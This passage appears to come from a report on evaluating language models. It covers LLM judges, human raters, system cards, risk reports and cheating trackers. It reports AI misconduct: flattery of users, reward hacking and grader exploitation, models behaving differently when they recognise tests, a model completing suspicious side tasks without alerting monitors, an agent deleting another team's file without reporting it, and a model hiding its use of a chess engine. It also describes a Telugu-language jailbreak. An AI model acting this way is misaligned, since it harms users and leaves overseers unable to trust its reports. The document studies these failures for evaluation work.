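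*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a possible blind spot of this kind. The researchers asked two models how to run a deepfake advertising campaign with a brand's spokesperson without permission. Both refused when asked in English. When asked in Telugu, both answered in English, and one gave step-by-step instructions followed by a short section on ethics. The LLM judge accepted that answer because it discussed ethics.

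One case can't establish a pattern, but it suggests what to test. The evaluator could delete the ethics section and run the judge again. If the judge now rejects the answer, the ethics section had been hiding the harmful content. The evaluator could also translate only the question into English to find out whether its language affected the verdict.

Some reversals happen by chance. An evaluator who checks 20 types of prompt at the 5% significance level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, so a surprising result needs new ratings before anyone acts on it. If the result holds up, the more trustworthy signal comes from whoever or whatever can check the content, which may be a fluent speaker for Telugu or a program that runs the tests for code.

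### Users against experts

The GPT-4o trial had this pattern, and controlled experiments have since reproduced it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated its responses 9% higher in quality and trusted it more, but they also felt about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In a second experiment, 804 people read about an invented conflict in which the public had judged the person to be in the wrong. The sycophantic answer again got quality ratings 9% higher, and its effects on people's judgement were larger.

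The results support treating users' approval as evidence of flattery (a likelihood ratio above 1), but they don't show how strong that evidence is. They are less clear about harm, because the study measured people's intentions rather than their actions. In the live conversations, the researchers also heard only one side of each conflict, so some participants may have been in the right.

Expectations can also make users' ratings differ from experts'. In the landing-page experiment by Morabito and colleagues, described earlier, people who had read an inflated description of a model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 before using it, compared with 4.79 for those who had read an unflattering one. After three tasks, changes in people's impressions correlated at 0.47 and 0.50, on two scales, with whether the model had met their expectations, but at only −0.01 and 0.11 with the quality of their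 finished work.

The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. Expectations and impressions both came from the same people's questionnaires, and measures that share a method tend to correlate. GPT-5's scores for the quality of the work correlated with human raters' scores at only about 0.30, which would weaken any measured link with quality. Its scores still carried some information, since they rose with the capability of the model. The study covered a single session with American crowd workers. They always did the most open-ended task last, so the study can't show whether expectations matter more for open-ended work or build up over time.

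Hiding the model's name limits the effect of expectations but not of flattery. Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. To check for flattery, an evaluator can show the same responses to people with no stake in the question. If users prefer an answer and these readers don't, flattery is a likely reason, although users may know something about their situation that the readers don't. Asking the users again a week later, when they have acted on the advice, would help distinguish these explanations.

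Users deserve more trust on whether an answer was clear, welcome and what they had asked for, while experts deserve more on accuracy, safety and delayed effects. Sometimes the two groups disagree and both are right. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, while some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. In a conflict like that, the developer has to decide how much warmth to give up for safety, and further measurement can't settle the question.

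### People split among themselves

An LLM judge is a poor tie-breaker when human raters disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) shows that judges picked a clear winner about as often when annotators had diverged as when they had largely agreed, and rarely rated the responses as tied. When people were divided over whether a model should have complied with a request or refused it, the judges tended to favour the response that complied. A developer who let the judge decide such cases would therefore be setting a policy on refusals by default.

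The evaluator can use the tests described earlier to tell whether a disagreement reflects noise or different values. If it reflects different values, the evaluator should report it. If the question has a factual answer that someone can look up, the evaluator should use that answer instead of relying on a vote or a judge.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

People can't review every response, so evaluators need a way to choose which ones to check. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, accept a judge's verdict only when the judge is confident enough. The method compares pairs of responses and works as follows:

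1. Prompt the judge several times, typically five, each time with a few examples of human choices, so that it imitates a different annotator. Average the probabilities it gives to each response. The higher average is its confidence.
2. On a few hundred pairs with human labels, find the lowest confidence threshold at which the judge still agrees with people often enough.
3. Start with a cheap judge. If its confidence is below its threshold, pass the pair to a stronger one.
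4. If the strongest judge is also unsure, give no verdict. The evaluator can send these pairs to people.

If α is the share of disagreement the evaluator will tolerate and λ is the threshold, the method guarantees that

$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1-\alpha$$

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. To achieve this, it uses an upper confidence limit on the disagreement rate instead of the rate itself. Suppose α and δ are both 10%, and a judge is confident on 200 labelled pairs and disagrees with people on 14 of them. Its disagreement rate is 7%, with an upper limit of 9.9%, so the threshold passes. With 15 disagreements the limit would be 10.5% and the threshold would fail.

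In a test on Chatbot Arena votes, Jung and colleagues set a target of 85% agreement with people and used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in that order. The method gave verdicts on 63.2% of pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 supplied only 17.5% of the verdicts. When GPT-4 judged every pair, it agreed with people about 78% of the time.

Having an LLM judge imitate several annotators is useful because judges are overconfident. On one set of chatbot comparisons, GPT-4's stated probabilities were off by about 22 percentage points on average, and the imitation method reduced this error to under 10 points. For Mistral-7B, the original probabilities did not help identify which of its verdicts were right.

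Annotators disagreed more about the pairs left without a verdict. On average, 81.5% of them chose the majority response for these pairs, compared with 90.2% for the rest. One person's rating will therefore often fail to settle an escalated case, so several ratings are better.

### Confident errors that nobody escalates

The method escalates only the pairs that a judge is unsure about, so it misses errors that the judge makes confidently. One model imitates all five annotators, so if it has a bias, all five may share it and agree. A stronger judge can't correct the mistake because it never receives the pair. Even if it did, it might repeat the error, since judges' errors are correlated.

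The guarantee also covers only agreement with the human labels, which may not reflect the target quality. If the people who supplied the labels liked flattery, a judge that confidently prefers flattering answers will agree with them and pass. If OpenAI had calibrated such a system on users' preferences, the system could have approved the April update with high confidence.

Rare faults can go undetected even when the labels are sound, because the guarantee covers only the average error rate. Suppose a judge is confidently wrong about every conversation with a distressed user, and these conversations account for 2% of the verdicts it gives. If it is wrong on 6% of the others, its total error rate is 7.9%, which still meets a 10% limit.

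Jung and colleagues tested one kind of change by setting the thresholds on responses from some models and applying them to others. The target was still met in more than 90% of runs. This result is encouraging for comparisons between ordinary chatbots, but it doesn't cover a model trained to score well with the judge or the people who supplied the labels.

Evaluators should also send people a random sample of the confident verdicts. A sample of about 150 responses gives a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 2% of them. The reviewers should not see the automated scores, a rule that *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* also sets for its expert stage. In that study, one judge reported hallucinations that the other four did not. No expert has graded the responses, so that judge may have been wrong, or the other four may have missed real hallucinations.

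## How the results are reported

Outsiders can weigh the signals themselves only if the developer publishes them separately. Most large developers describe a new model in a system card, a technical document that explains how they trained and tested the model and why they released it. Anthropic's cards present several kinds of evidence about alignment side by side, and the company then uses that evidence to give an overall judgment in words, such as "very low" risk.

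### The evidence in one card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has over 200 pages, and nearly 70 of them assess alignment. The main evidence about behaviour comes from:

- staff who used the model before release, and outside users who had opted in to a pilot
- tests of reward hacking, which means satisfying a task's checks without doing what the task intended
- a review of training data
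- an automated behavioural audit
- tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs

The audit covers the widest range of behaviour. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the version that Anthropic used for the later Claude Mythos Preview, describes how it works:

1. People write about 1,150 descriptions of scenarios.
2. An investigator model acts out each scenario with the model under test. It can set the model's standing instructions, play the user, invent the results of tools, write the start of the model's reply, and rewind the conversation to try something else.
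3. A separate judge model scores the model's behaviour on about 30 dimensions, which cover safety, honesty, character and possible obstacles to evaluation.

Each model goes through 2,300 sessions, about two per scenario. Because the investigator is looking for bad behaviour, the scores show how a model behaves under pressure, not how often ordinary users will encounter such behaviour. Scores are easiest to compare within one card because the investigator and judge can change between cards. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 in these roles, and neither was available when it published the Opus 4.6 card. Changing the judge alone can shift scores, as Sunkavalli's essay study found.

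Pilot use can reveal faults that are too rare for the audit to catch. A fault that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 has a 79% chance of never appearing in 2,300 sessions, even if the audit's conversations are as likely to trigger it as real ones. Pilot users also bring real tasks, which look less like tests to the model. Their reports are limited because nobody may know how many uneventful conversations there were for each complaint. In a later card, Anthropic separates informal reports from systematic monitoring of internal use, which makes this easier to judge.

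Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 misbehaved about as rarely overall as its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The system card also lists two specific problems that the overall rate alone would not show. The model sometimes took risky actions in coding and computer use without asking the user, and it had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors.

The clearest use of human judgement in the card is to assess capability. Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, which would have required stricter safeguards. The model exceeded most of the thresholds on short automated tasks, but none of the 16 employees in an internal survey thought it could do the job with current or near-future tools. Anthropic relied mainly on the survey and on qualitative impressions.

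That was reasonable, since the tasks were short compared with the job, but the survey is weak evidence. Even if the 16 were a random sample, 0 out of 16 would be compatible with up to 17% of similar staff disagreeing. All of them worked for the developer. Some also thought the model could already do the job with powerful enough scaffolding, which is the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. An experimental scaffold had more than doubled the model's result on one test. Readers can raise these objections only because Anthropic published the number and type of respondents.

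### Better aligned and more dangerous

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview as its most capable frontier model, with a large increase in benchmark scores. *Section 4a*, which summarizes part of the model's system card, quotes two judgments that seem to conflict. Anthropic called the model its best-aligned "by a significant margin", but also thought it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any model it had released.

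Both can be true because alignment tests measure how often a model misbehaves, while risk also depends on how much harm it could do. A simple version is

$$\text{expected harm} = N \times p \times h \times (1-m)$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks, $p$ the share in which the model takes a misaligned action, $h$ the average harm if nobody stops the action, and $m$ the share of that harm that safeguards prevent. This table uses invented numbers:

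| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per year | 1 million | 2 million |
| Misaligned actions | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 1 in 50,000 tasks |
| Misaligned actions per year | 100 | 40 |
| Average harm per action | 1 unit | 10 units |
| Harm that safeguards prevent | 50% | 50% |
| Expected harm per year | 50 units | 200 units |

The new model takes a fifth as many misaligned actions per task, but its expected harm is four times as high, mostly because its greater capability raises the harm per action. Developers can count some misaligned actions, but they have to estimate the harm from catastrophes that have never happened and allow for misalignment that the tests missed. The risk verdict therefore involves far more judgement than an audit score.

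Later cards also need careful reading. Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date, as measured by its automated behavioural audit. It then described Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression on overall misaligned behaviour in the audit. These comparisons don't show how much risk either model poses.

Verbal labels for risk are easy to misread. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The summary had listed alignment risk as "low", but the rating in the body of the card was "very low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its estimate for catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low" seven weeks later. Anyone who had read only the uncorrected summary would not have known that this was an increase. A numerical range, even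 a wide one, would make such changes clearer.

### What the Opus 4.8 tests measured

Anthropic judged the alignment risk of Claude Opus 4.8 to be very low, though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. A June 2026 critique of the model's card questioned the tests' construct validity, meaning whether they measured what was needed to support this judgment. It raised concerns about hidden reasoning, awareness of tests and the choice of judges.

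Anthropic reviewed what the model wrote during training and found that in about 0.1% of episodes the model speculated about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task's intent. When Anthropic analyzed the model's internal activity, it found signs of this kind of exploitation in about 0.5% of sampled episodes, and of some awareness of grading in about 5%. If the internal measure is right, monitoring the written reasoning misses most cases. But Anthropic notes that the 0.5% depends on the analysis prompt's wording and includes cases it considers benign. It also acknowledges that written reasoning alone may not reveal awareness of grading.

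The second concern is that models may behave better when they recognise a test. When the UK AI Security Institute asked Opus 4.8 to tell evaluations from real use, the model was right 79% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to this awareness, deception and cooperation with misuse increased moderately. Anthropic concluded that awareness of testing may make the model modestly more honest, and that the effect had not led to more misaligned outward behaviour. If so, the test results are somewhat better than behaviour in real use would be. The size of the effect is uncertain because suppressing one meaningless pattern, as a control, reduced the model's mentions of testing about as much as suppressing the relevant ones.

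Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, described earlier, also included conflicting measures, but it had a more informative control. This was a comparable run in which the scorer couldn't see the model's reasoning, and it pointed to the accidental penalty as the cause.

The critique's last concern was that the audit's investigator and judge were both Claude models, so the judge might share the assumptions of the model it was scoring. In Kohli's panel, models from different developers made many of the same mistakes, so a judge from another company would probably help less than one might hope. Human ratings of a random sample of audit transcripts would be a better check. The critique's overall claim was that some of the verdicts were stated more confidently than the methods justified, not that Opus 4.8 was unsafe.

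### Agreeing on low risk for different reasons

The outside evaluation group METR (2026) had already raised the problem of test awareness in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR disagreed with the report mainly over how well the alignment assessment could detect misalignment if the model recognised the tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. These include the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. However, Anthropic considers safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if pervasive misalignment has gone unnoticed. If its alignment tests missed such misalignment, the case for low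 risk would therefore depend largely on the models' limited capabilities.

METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

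How long the verdict holds depends on why the risk is low. If the reason is good alignment, a more capable model that is equally well aligned might still be acceptable. But if the reason is limited capability, the case weakens with every stronger model, even if audit scores stay the same. Anthropic lists among the limitations that capabilities could change suddenly with scale and that test awareness may be more common than it believes.

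METR's review was relatively lightweight. METR relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, so it checked the argument but did not test the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but METR states that Anthropic made no redactions and that none of the conclusions changed before publication.

### One cheating rate from 25 scenarios

Developers produce most of the evidence in their own cards, so measurements by other organisations are useful. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports how often 20 models cheat as agents on ordinary tasks. Its headline figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. This is 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

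The scenarios in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

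The largest differences are too big to be due to chance. Even if Gemini 3.8 Flash either always or never cheated in each scenario, the margin of error on its 62.8% would be about 20 points. Small differences are less certain because a single scenario can contribute up to 4 points to the average. The 3.3-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 could therefore come from one scenario.

An average also doesn't show where the cheating happens. A model could score 4% by always cheating in one scenario and never in the others, or by cheating 4% of the time in all of them. With ten runs per scenario, the margin of error would be about 8 points in the first case and 2.4 in the second, if the scenarios are treated as a sample of a wider range of tasks. The first model would also need a different fix, since its fault is specific to one scenario. The tracker's front page doesn't give margins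 of error or the number of runs. If each scenario had only five runs, every score would be a multiple of 0.8%, but GPT-6.2 Sol's is 1.1%, so some scenarios probably have several variants.

The rate counts every incident equally, whether the agent destroys another team's work or takes a harmless shortcut. An agent that gives up immediately would score 0%, so readers also need to know how many tasks each model completed honestly. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, reports both figures for 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, so they solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly. An earlier audit found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. That figure is not directly comparable with the 37.1% because it is a share of logs, not passes, and comes from a different set of runs.

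Results can also depend on how a task is worded. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra that a chess game would test "your ability", and the model used a chess engine in all 20 attempts. After Hoang defined ability as the model's own reasoning, it used the engine in none of five attempts. The original instruction was ambiguous, so calling all 20 attempts cheating seems harsh. But the model never disclosed that it had used the engine, which is a fault however the instruction is interpreted.

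Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, considers both human inspection and LLM judges potentially unreliable for identifying cheating. He instead plants shortcuts in the tasks and uses software to detect when a model takes them. This gives dependable counts for the planted shortcuts, but not for any others that a model finds.

The results may not carry over to more serious settings. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that low-stakes cheating is a warning about high-stakes behaviour. This is plausible because training on narrow misbehaviour can make a model behave badly elsewhere. A low rate of cheating is weaker evidence of safety, because a model that behaves well on routine tasks may still misbehave when it has more to gain.

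### A specimen table

A developer could put the most important information about each quality in one table. The model and all the numbers in this one are invented.

| Quality | Judge, raw | Judge, corrected (95% interval) | Human result and raters | Reward score compared with previous model | Unresolved conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable medical answers | 88% | 81% (77–85%) | 80% of 200 answers; 3 pharmacists | +0.6; used in training | None found |
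| Harmful requests refused | 97% | 96% (94–98%) | 96% of 300 replies; 4 safety specialists | +0.1; held out | In a separate Swahili test, people count 41 of 50 replies as refusals and the judge counts 49 |
| Answers free of flattery | 90% | 75% (70–80%) | 74% of 250 answers; 5 readers with no stake in them | +0.9; used in training | Users prefer the new model in 62% of comparisons |
| Failed steps reported honestly | 94% | 93% (89–97%) | 93% of 150 task records; 4 engineers | No score | Pilot users found 3 unreported deletions in an unknown number of tasks |

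Comparing the raw score with the corrected one shows how large the correction was. The judge's scores were 15 points too high on flattery but only 1 point too high on refusals, so readers should trust them less on flattery. Raw scores also allow comparison with older reports that used the same judge and published only raw scores.

The corrected score is the one to use for decisions, and it can rank the model's weaknesses differently from the raw score. Medical answers look weakest on raw scores, but after correction flattery is clearly a bigger problem than refusals or honest reporting, and probably a bigger one than medical answers. The interval shows whether the evidence is strong enough to act on. If the developer requires at least 80% of medical answers to be acceptable, an interval from 77% to 85% doesn't settle whether the model passes.

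In the human column, the result is more precise when there are more responses, but what it measures depends on who the raters are. If an answer recommends a drug dose, three pharmacists can check the dose, while a thousand crowd workers may only agree on which answer sounds better. The developer should also state whether the raters work for the company and, if they often disagree, how much their ratings differ.

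The reward score is reported as a difference from the previous model on the same prompts, because a single reward score has no fixed zero. The note on training is there because a developer that had trained the model to raise this score would expect a rise of 0.9 whether or not the answers improved. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) similarly says that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the tests. A judge's score needs the same note if the judge was used at all in training.

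The last column shows conflicts that an overall average would hide. Anthropic did something similar for Mythos 5.1. A version of the model without its harmlessness training scored in a range associated with the company's threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to separate strong models and used simulated people as targets. Each entry in this column should include the next test and its date. For example, fluent speakers could rate the disputed Swahili replies again without seeing the judge's verdicts.
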